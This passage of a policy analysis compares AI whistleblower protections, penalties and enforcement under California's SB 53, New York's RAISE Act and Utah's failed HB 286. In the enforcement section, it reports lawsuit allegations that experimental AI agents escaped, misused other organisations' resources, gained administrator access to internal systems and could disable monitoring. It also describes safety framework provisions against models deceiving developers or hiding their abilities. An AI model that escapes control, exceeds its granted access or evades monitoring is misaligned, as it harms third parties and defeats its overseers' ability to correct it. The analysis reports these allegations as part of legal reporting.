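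Damages are least certain for a safety researcher who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, the kind of report SB 53 newly protects. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the usual Labor Code remedies apply in this case. Luskin finds the statute unclear, but notes that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy.

Utah's bill was more explicit about what a court could order the company to do: reinstate the employee, pay her actual damages and legal costs, and give her twice the back pay it owed, with interest. If she earned $15,000 a month and spent ten months out of work, she could receive $300,000 in back pay, before interest. New York allows back pay without doubling it, or $150,000 in this example, but a court can add punitive damages if the company acted wilfully or maliciously.

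Utah's bill let an employer claim its legal costs from an employee whose suit had no reasonable basis or who had knowingly or recklessly reported something false. New York's courts can also award costs against an employee whose suit had no basis in law or fact. SB 53's section on employee protections contains no such rule.

Fines do little to deter retaliation in any of the three states. The million-dollar penalties in SB 53 and HB 286 are for violating other duties. The Institute puts California's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, the same as New York's. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes.

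| | California: covered employees | California: other employees | New York: section 740 | Utah: HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff responsible for critical safety incident risks | All employees | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | All employees of frontier developers |
| What | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53 | Violations of any law | Violations of any law; substantial dangers to the public | Substantial threats to the public or a minor; violations of the bill |
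| To whom | Attorney general, federal authority, responsible colleagues | Any government agency, responsible colleagues | Supervisor first, then almost any public body | State AI office in writing; company's reporting process |
| Proof | Company must meet the higher standard | Company must meet the higher standard | Company may show other grounds | Employee must prove the cause |
| Remedies | Injunction, fees; damages less certain | Injunction, damages | Back pay, reinstatement, possible punitive damages | Double back pay, reinstatement, damages |

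### A sales engineer finds a broken promise

Suppose a sales engineer at a large frontier developer demonstrates models to business customers. The company's safety plan promises that, before every release, an outside party will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. While preparing a demonstration, she finds messages showing that the company released its latest model without this test.

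In California, she is almost certainly not a covered employee. But departing from the plan violates SB 53, so section 1102.5 protects her if she tells the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services or a manager. If the company fires her, it must meet the same high standard of proof as if it had fired a safety researcher. However, she may not be able to use the anonymous channel.

In New York, the same failure will violate the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. The employee would have to tell her supervisor first, unless she reasonably believed that he already knew and would do nothing. After that, she could go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The RAISE Act does not let private individuals sue over violations of the act, but she could still sue under section 740.

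Utah's bill would have let an employee use the anonymous channel or write to the state AI office without warning anyone first. It would not have protected an employee who emailed the attorney general.

If the plan says only that the company "may" use outside testers, however, skipping the test breaks no promise, and in California she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated some other rule. A vague plan therefore weakens both the protection of staff who might report on it and the attorney general's case. If she had instead found a serious danger that the plan overlooked, she would have had no statutory protection in California for reporting it. New York and Utah would have protected her as long as the danger was specific and substantial.

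An employee's protection depends as much on where she works as on what she finds. Most of the major developers are in California, and an employee in San Francisco who tried to sue under Utah's bill would have faced a dispute over which state's law governed her job. The gaps in California's rules therefore affect the most employees.

### Early cases and a federal bill

California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on reports from covered employees every year from 1 January 2027, so there is no official count yet. The closest thing to a test is a lawsuit that a former xAI engineer filed in a California court in June 2026. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his allegation that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok. He now heads an AI safety think tank,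 according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). SB 53's special protection could help him only if his job included responsibility for critical safety incidents and his warnings concerned catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. Discriminatory bias would not qualify as a catastrophic risk, but section 1102.5 could cover a report of illegal discrimination.

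A federal law could close many of these gaps. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025, and it was still a bill when Luskin assessed it that October. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the industry who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. It would also void agreements, permitted under SB 53, that force employees to take such claims to private arbitration instead of court.

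## How are the duties enforced, and what has enforcement shown so far?

A large frontier developer that violates SB 53 risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's act and Utah's bill set the same limit for a first violation but raise it to $3 million for each later one. A court orders the company to pay the penalty to the state, and people harmed by the violation receive none of it. A civil penalty involves no criminal conviction.

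In California and New York, the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. Utah's bill set only a maximum penalty and gave courts no guidance on when to order less.

### What the penalties add up to

A company that committed three violations would owe at most $3 million in California. In New York or Utah, it would owe at most $7 million, with up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the minimum for a large frontier developer, these maximums are 0.6% and 1.4% of that revenue, or about two and five days' worth. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $7 million in about three hours. Under the text that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the maximum for the same three violations would have been $70 million.

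California limits penalties to $1 million per violation, while Utah and New York allow up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the gap grows with the number of violations. Ten violations could cost up to $10 million in California and $28 million in Utah or New York.

All these sums depend on how a court counts violations, and none of the texts defines a single violation. If a company releases five models without a test that its safety plan promises, a court could find one violation or five. The count could matter more than the limit on the penalty for each violation. If each incident counted separately, a developer that hid 80 reportable incidents could owe up to $80 million in California and $238 million in New York.

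The New York and Utah texts are also unclear about what counts as a later violation. The $7 million figure is probably right, because both texts refer to a "subsequent violation", not a violation after a judgment. But a company might argue that the $3 million limit applies only after a court has penalised it once. If a court agreed, three violations in a single lawsuit would cost the company no more than in California.

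### Which violations carry a penalty

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, like SB 53, lists four grounds for a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document that complies with the act, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety plan. Utah's bill instead penalised any violation of its transparency and child protection provisions.

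Utah's approach would have covered some duties that the lists leave out, such as keeping the full version of a redacted document for five years. In New York, a company that deleted the full version after a month would violate the RAISE Act, but none of the four grounds would clearly apply.

In all three texts, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers in California and New York have a few duties but face no civil penalty for ignoring them. Utah's ban on false statements likewise covered smaller developers without penalizing them. For example, a developer with $200 million in revenue could conceal a fatal loss of control and owe no civil penalty under the statute that required it to report the incident.

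California may be able to use its Unfair Competition Law to penalize small developers that fail to report. The law bans "unlawful" business practices, and courts have long allowed that word to cover violations of other statutes. The attorney general could argue that failing to report under SB 53 is such a practice and seek up to $2,500 per violation, but no court has decided whether that argument works.

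### Who can go to court

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York's act expressly bars private lawsuits over violations. In Utah, the attorney general would have sued "on behalf of the office", meaning the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The bill does not specify whether the attorney general could have sued if that office objected.

The family of someone killed by a model could not sue the developer under New York's act, even if the developer had ignored its own safety plan. They could still bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, because the act leaves rights under other laws intact. The act also preserves the developer's defence that another person or company was responsible. Utah's HB 286 likewise leaves other legal duties and remedies in place.

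The penalty provisions authorize monetary penalties but do not mention court orders to repair a safeguard or withdraw a model, so an attorney general who wants such an order has to rely on another law. In New York, that could be section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business.

### Three state offices

| | California | New York | Utah |
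|---|---|---|---|
| State office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Power to make rules | Can designate federal reporting standards | Can make rules to carry out the act and add reporting or publication duties | Could set up incident reporting and a federal alternative |
| Registration | None | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes | None |
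| Source of money | State funds | Charges to large frontier developers | State funds, including penalties collected |
| Fines by the office itself | None | $1,000 a day for registration failures | None |

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives and passes on information. It told the legislature that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable, but SB 53 does not make that opinion binding on the attorney general, who decides whether to sue. The office has experience with emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. That experience helps when a dangerous model requires a quick response, but it helps much less in judging whether a company's tests match its safety plan.

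HB 286 would have given Utah's existing AI office more work, but it appropriated no money. The bill's enforcement account would have started empty, so unless the legislature funded it in advance, the attorney general would have had to pay for a first case from another source. The account was reserved for the attorney general's office, so the AI office would not have received a share for reading reports.

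Funding enforcement from penalties can tempt officials to pursue cases that pay well. HB 286 reduced that risk by requiring the legislature to release the money before it could be spent. The bill covered so few companies that the account might have stayed empty for years.

None of the three texts expressly authorizes its office to inspect a developer's systems or demand internal test results. The offices depend on what companies send them, and an attorney general who wants more information has to use general investigative powers such as subpoenas.

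### Registration and fees in New York

New York's act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not let the office reject a statement because a model is unsafe. The statement covers the company's names and addresses, its owners and three contact people, but not its models' abilities.

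The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50%, and many have no such owner. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

If a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. At that rate, a fine would take nearly three years to reach $1 million. But the company would also owe its unpaid share of costs, so it couldn't save money by staying unregistered. The attorney general could probably seek the larger penalty too, because the statement is a document the act requires companies to send to the state. The clause on daily fines applies to "any person"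 with a "large frontier model", which the act never defines, but only large developers have to file.

The office divides its operating costs among large developers "in pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for a first violation. A company that follows the rules could pay more in fees than in penalties. This funding allows the office's budget to grow with its work, which may improve enforcement more than a higher penalty would.

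The office's rulemaking power also affects what the attorney general can penalise. If the office required companies to submit a detailed account after each incident, the attorney general could probably penalise a company that refused for failing to send a document required under the act. Breaking a rule about conduct, such as one requiring constant monitoring of test models, would fit none of the four grounds for a penalty unless the company had promised the same thing in its safety plan.

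New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, made its first hire for the new office in September 2026. The portal where companies register opened on 10 November, about seven weeks before the act takes effect. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit for AI. The new office's staff will have had little time to prepare for the 72-hour incident reports when the act takes effect.

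### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

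OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

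OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

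Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its evidence is a problem because the company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to ask for the test results, though it does not prove that the new model crossed OpenAI's own threshold. A court would first have to decide what the framework required, and then whether OpenAI's tests adequately showed that the condition was not met.

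OpenAI did not publish its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its designated plan for California, until late May. In February, it could hardly argue that the Preparedness Framework was merely voluntary without raising the question of which published plan it was following instead, and having no plan would have been a violation. A similar complaint filed now, based on the Preparedness Framework, would be harder to win because OpenAI could point to the newer plan.

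The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. California has announced no penalty over the release. Officials may have found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have looked into it. SB 53 does not require them to answer a complaint from the public.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The dispute suggests that even a modest rule can be hard to enforce when a court has to interpret language the company wrote.

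### The investigation of OpenAI

California took much more visible action after the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation, and on 30 September his office served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. According to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

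California was unhappy with OpenAI's answers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company supplied "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, even a subpoena did not quickly produce the detail that a fuller incident report might have contained from the start.

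On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint describes a separate episode in which experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

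### Does the lawsuit rely on SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares, as river pollution does. Xinhua and Smalley report the same two legal bases, and they give the penalty as the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53's $1 million. The state is not presenting the case as an SB 53 enforcement action, though a violation of SB 53 could still support the claim that OpenAI engaged in "unlawful" practices.

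Some of the allegations sound like SB 53 violations. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. But under SB 53, the state would have to show that those policies were part of the published safety plan, or that the misleading statements concerned catastrophic risk or OpenAI's compliance with that plan. The Unfair Competition Law has no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. SB 53 does not directly require secure test environments, which are central to the complaint.

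The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks restitution of money or property the company improperly obtained, and any profits from the violations.

The $2,500 penalty applies to each violation by each defendant. With two defendants liable for every violation, the state would need to prove 200 violations to reach $1 million. That may not be hard if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation. With 100,000 misled customers, the limit would be $250 million per defendant. If the court counts only the main security failures, the total could be smaller than a single SB 53 penalty.

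OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI also says it notified the affected organisations and that the July incident did not affect its own customers' data or services.

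The claim that the problem is widespread has some support. According to Johnson, evaluation groups such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. But a common practice can still be unsafe, and other companies' failures would not settle whether OpenAI misled its users. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

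### Do penalties of this size deter?

The penalties are most likely to work where complying takes little effort. Publishing a plan or filing a short incident report takes some staff time, and a company has little reason to risk a $1 million penalty and a public lawsuit to avoid that. The penalties may deter less when following the plan means delaying a product. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $9.6 million a week, more than the $7 million maximum for three violations in New York. A delay would rarely stop all of a company's income, but the largest developers earn far more than that, and releasing a model before a rival may be worth more than a week's sales.

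Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. If a company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the state will discover and prove a violation, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000. The narrow reporting duties and the lack of inspection powers keep that chance low. Raising the limit tenfold or making violations easier to detect would strengthen deterrence.

The penalty limit also stays the same if the violation contributes to a disaster, so a company that skipped a promised safeguard and thereby helped cause hundreds of deaths would still face at most $1 million for a first violation. Claims by the victims could cost it far more. Ordinary liability, which the acts preserve but do not expand, is therefore the main financial deterrent against the worst outcomes.

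Several states have shown that they can sue an AI developer without a frontier AI law. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages and profits (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October in coordinated but separate cases. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints and claims similar to those that states had recently settled with Meta (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These suits are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, so they put little pressure on a company to secure models that it hasn't released.

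Private groups are trying to fill that gap. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents besides the Hugging Face one, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order, not damages. They may struggle to get one, because private plaintiffs under this law generally must show that they themselves lost money or property.

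Public accusations can hurt a company before any court rules, and they may worry customers, investors and other states' attorneys general more than a $1 million penalty would. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company had published both its framework and a safety report on the new model. But California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidential, so a company could violate those reporting duties without any outside watchdog noticing.

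Publicity may also hurt companies that study and disclose risks more than those that don't. Boone notes that Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's reports that its internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models were becoming harder to supervise. A developer that never studied the problem, or kept the results to itself, would have given the state less to quote. Penalties for failing to report are meant to counter the temptation to avoid or withhold such findings, but they can do so only for incidents that companies are legally required to report.

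## How did the Utah bill fail?

HB 286 never came to a final vote in either chamber of the Utah Legislature. A House committee backed it unanimously on 27 January 2026. The full House put it on hold on 5 February and never took it up again. The White House memo opposing the bill is dated 12 February, a week later, so it can't have prompted the hold, although earlier pressure from Washington might have.

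### From the committee to the House floor

National advocacy groups helped Fiefia, a former Google employee, develop the bill and put him in touch with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, according to the Deseret News (2026). Gordon-Levitt drew a crowd at the hearing, and lawmakers left other committees to take pictures with him.

KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies* names some of the witnesses on both sides. Elizabeth Jenkins, an adviser to the Child First Policy Center, and Ally Terry, co-founder of G-Rated School, spoke in favour. The two opponents were May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute and Andrew Wood of TechNet. Kennedy objected that the bill left AI companies to work out what "severe emotional distress" means in children, who are not good at regulating their emotions. Wood said the bill would make Utah "an outlier nationally".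 That was true of the child protection plan but much less so of the rest of the bill, which closely followed California's law.

Some committee members who voted for the bill had doubts. Representative Paul Cutler wanted clearer definitions, and Representative Leah Hansen said families also had a responsibility to keep children safe. More than two weeks before the memo, critics were arguing that the bill went against the Trump administration's goals for AI.

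On 5 February the bill reached its third reading, when the House debates a bill and takes its final vote. Fiefia argued for the bill on the floor, but UPR reported that House Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to "circle" it, and the House agreed.

Circling holds a bill in its place on the calendar. Under the Utah Legislature's *Title HR4. House Floor Procedures*, a motion to circle a bill needs a majority of the members present. Only the bill's House sponsor can then move to uncircle it, which takes another majority. Fiefia could therefore have made that motion at any time, but he would have needed a majority to side with him against the House majority leader. Passing the bill would then have taken 38 of the House's 75 votes.

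He also had a deadline, because the House may not consider its own members' bills after the 42nd day of the 45-day session unless 50 members vote to suspend the rule. The session ended on 6 March, so the 42nd day was 3 March. The House sent HB 286 back to its Rules Committee that day.

On 6 March the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the opening words that give a bill legal force. A bill that loses this clause is dead, though the rules allow a member to introduce an identical one later. Better Utah, an advocacy group that supported HB 286, lists the strike in its bill tracker under the Clerk of the House, which suggests it was routine paperwork at the end of the session.

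### House or Senate?

Every action in the Utah Legislature's record of HB 286 took place in the House, which contradicts Broadband Breakfast's report of 29 November 2026 that the bill had "died in the Senate".

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 19 January | Legislature publishes the bill |
| 20 January | House introduces it |
| 27 January | Committee adopts the substitute and recommends it, 8–0 |
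| 5 February | House gives the bill its third reading and circles it |
| 3 March | House returns it to the Rules Committee |
| 6 March | House strikes the enacting clause and files the bill among those not passed |

Better Utah's tracker leaves every Senate stage blank, and BillTrack50 gives no date for the bill moving to the Senate. Saying that HB 286 died in the Senate is an understandable mistake, since the White House addressed its memo to a senator and Fiefia's other AI bill, on companion chatbots, did die there. KSL made a bigger mistake by first reporting that HB 286 had passed, but later corrected it.

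UPR correctly identifies the chamber where the bill died but reports that the memo arrived "just days" before Snider's motion. The legislative record shows only one circling, on 5 February, and a separate web page about the bill, dated 10 February, already lists it as circled.

### What Utah's leaders said about the memo

The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* made the memo public on 15 February and reported that it had gone to Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore Jr.

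Cullimore's office did not respond to Axios, but his earlier views offer a clue to his position. In 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, he signed a letter by Fiefia about it and criticised the draft moratorium as too broad. According to Tomco's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*, he also said that federal conditions on "foundational regulation" would be appropriate. If he meant rules for companies that build the underlying models, HB 286 was the kind of state law he was willing to give up.

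The Senate sponsor of HB 286 was another Republican, Michael McKell. He said on 17 February that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when reporters asked (KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026)).

House Speaker Mike Schultz gave a similar reason. He told reporters that he could understand some of the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". That description doesn't fit HB 286 very well. The bill dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, but it placed duties on companies and gave the federal government no instructions. Schultz said the House would keep studying HB 286 and would "for sure" go ahead with the chatbot bill.

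Governor Spencer Cox was the most openly critical of the White House. On 19 February, at a Politico event in Washington, he said that regulation "should be left to the states". He distinguished between a company developing a model to compete with China and one selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", and said he would step in against the second. His remarks supported the child protection half of HB 286 more strongly than the half on catastrophic risk.

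At first, Fiefia avoided open conflict with the White House. He thanked it for its engagement, acknowledged that they "did not fully align on the path forward", and told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a partnership. By late March he was more direct, and in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) he blamed the administration's intervention for the lack of a vote.

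### No amendments after the memo

An Axios source, citing conversations with the administration, said the White House offered no changes that would have made the bill acceptable. The source said a White House official had made clear that Fiefia could do nothing to satisfy him. The account is anonymous and second-hand, but it is consistent with the description of the bill as "unfixable".

Fiefia said he still hoped to find common ground. The House rules would have let him propose a substitute once the bill was uncircled, such as one that kept only the child protection plan. But the legislature's record lists no version after the January substitute. After the session, he said he would work with industry in the following months to "refine the approach".

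### The campaigns and the polls

By 10 February, the Utah Parent Teacher Association and Parents United supported the bill, while the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah, opposed it. After the memo, ParentsRISE!, which includes parents who have lost children to online harms, wrote to Cox and legislative leaders asking them to move the bill forward. The group called HB 286 "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had offered neither specific objections nor amendments (Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

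Conservatives outside Utah also supported the effort, but some of their help came too late. On 4 March, the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) described Utah Republicans as "advancing" the bill, but the House had sent it back to the Rules Committee the day before. That week, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressuring their colleagues in Utah, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

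Supporters relied on two polls. Secure AI Project and Encode AI commissioned the first. The bill's launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, says in its headline material that 90% of Utah voters support the bill. It then describes a more general result, that 90% of voters supported requiring AI developers to adopt safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children. That includes the 76% of all voters who "strongly" supported the requirement. The announcement also reports that 71% worried more that Utah would regulate AI too little than too much. It does not give the sample size or the exact questions.

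The second poll came from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has generally supported Trump but criticises his AI policy. The institute surveyed 6,200 voters nationwide, including more than 500 in Utah, according to an opinion piece in the Deseret News. More than 70% of the Utah voters wanted AI companies to be "held seriously liable" if their systems significantly damaged public infrastructure or if someone used the systems to seriously harm people. With a random sample of 500, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the majority is clear. But HB 286 did not create liability for such harm, so the poll measured support for a tougher kind of law. Neither poll, as its sponsors presented it, had voters weigh the bill against the White House's objections.

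### How much did the memo matter?

The hold on 5 February is the main reason to doubt that the memo caused the bill to fail. Axios reported on 15 February that White House officials had urged Fiefia several times "over the past two weeks" not to move the bill forward. Those conversations could have begun around 1 February, a few days before Snider's motion. White House pressure may therefore have led to the motion, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. UPR gives no reason for the motion, and a majority leader might hold a bill simply because negotiations are unfinished.

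It is easier to explain why the bill stayed on hold. Schultz and McKell both pointed to the administration's concerns, and Fiefia blamed its intervention. The progress of Fiefia's chatbot bill suggests that the House had time for AI legislation and was willing to pass a bill of his. A House committee backed that bill by eight votes to one on 12 February, the date of the memo, and the full House passed it almost unanimously eight days later. HB 286 had been ready for a vote for 26 days when it died at the end of the session, so the deadline does not explain why the House had not voted on it.

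Leaders may also have had their own objections. According to Utah News Dispatch, Republican leaders were unwilling to regulate the development of technology because strict laws could drive companies to other countries. Fiefia insisted that HB 286 didn't regulate development, but it did regulate developers, while the chatbot bill regulated a product. Leaders who already disliked regulating developers might have found the memo a convenient reason to drop the bill.

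The evidence that industry lobbying stopped the bill is weaker. TechNet and the Abundance Institute opposed the bill openly, but the committee approved it unanimously after hearing from both. Schultz cited the administration's concerns when he explained the delay. Companies could have lobbied leaders privately, or through the White House, without leaving a public record.

Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* called HB 286 "among the first apparent casualties" of the federal campaign against state AI rules. An AI bill of rights sought by Republican Governor Ron DeSantis also stalled in Florida after reported opposition from the administration.

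White House pressure was probably the main reason the House never returned to HB 286, and the memo made that pressure public and official. It is much less certain that the bill would otherwise have become law, because it still needed to pass the Senate. The Senate rejected even the chatbot bill, which Cullimore sponsored and which no comparable White House memo opposed.

### Utah after the session

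The defeat did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. By April he was running for the state Senate on a pledge to tackle AI (Associated Press, *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2026). On 23 June he beat the sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and by November he was senator-elect. Primary results depend on many things besides one bill, so this is weak evidence of how voters felt about HB 286. It does show that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win easily in that district.

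Cox returned to the subject after the Hugging Face break-in, which he said "should be very concerning to everyone". On 14 September he published an open letter calling on Congress to create a national framework for frontier AI, with mandatory incident reports, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluations of the most advanced models (KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*). HB 286 also included the first two, and the third goes further than the bill did. He also wanted the United States to stop selling China the components needed for advanced AI, but did not ask for a moratorium on development.

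In February Cox had wanted to leave regulation to the states, but now he was asking for consistent federal rules on how companies develop frontier models. The two positions are compatible if states still control how companies sell AI products to children, which Cox had distinguished from model development in February. On the day Cox asked for federal rules, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that other Republican governors joined Cox and Democratic governors in urging federal action.

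Utah lawmakers expect to write more AI rules, but their known plans for 2027 concern other subjects. *It’s too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (Rikard-Bell, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers wanted to limit AI use in election campaigns. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) described in September how the state's AI office is letting companies test new products under customised oversight while it studies where Utah needs regulation.

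In March, KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* predicted a revised and perhaps narrower version of HB 286 for the next session. Fiefia had not announced one by late November, when Broadband Breakfast still listed the bill's return as an open question. If he tries again in 2027, he will have to start in the Senate.

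## Why did the White House oppose the Utah bill directly?

The White House gave almost no explanation for opposing HB 286. In a one-sentence memo dated 12 February 2026, its office for relations with state governments gave a single reason, that the bill "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". In the memo, the office named no clause, cited no law and asked for no changes. Any account of the White House's motives is therefore an inference from what officials said and did before and afterwards.

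It isn't certain who decided to send the memo, but Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was believed to have led the intervention. Sacks had also been the main advocate of the December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. His statements about state laws in general are probably the best guide to the administration's thinking.

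### What the December 2025 order does

Trump signed the order on 11 December. The text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It directs federal agencies to take several steps:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy.
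- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws, identifying "onerous" ones and any that the task force should look at.
- Commerce also had 90 days to make states with onerous laws ineligible for some of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. Its 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its list.
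- The Federal Trade Commission had 90 days to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a proposal for a federal law.

The only state law named in the order is Colorado's, which banned "algorithmic discrimination" and did not address catastrophic risk. But two of the steps closely fit transparency laws like SB 53. Commerce's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution, and the communications commission's standard would cover the same subject as SB 53. HB 286 consisted largely of disclosure and reporting duties, so it was a more natural target than the order's criticism of ideological bias suggests.

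Almost none of these steps could affect a bill that had not yet passed. The list covers existing laws, and the task force cannot challenge a bill until it becomes law. The partial exception is the provision on discretionary grants, under which agencies may make grants conditional on a state "not enacting" an AI law that conflicts with the policy. The memo to Utah does not mention grants.

### Did the exception for child safety protect HB 286?

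The order's exception for child safety applies only to the proposal for a federal law. Section 8(b) bars the two White House advisers from proposing to override "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety. The sections on the task force, the Commerce list and funding contain no such exception, so if Utah had enacted a child protection plan, the order would not have stopped the Justice Department from suing over it. Utah could not have enforced the exception anyway, because the order creates no rights against the federal government.

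Sacks promised more than this in public. In a radio interview on 16 December, transcribed in Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), he said the administration would not challenge the states in some areas, such as child safety, and that the order listed these areas. The White House also said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

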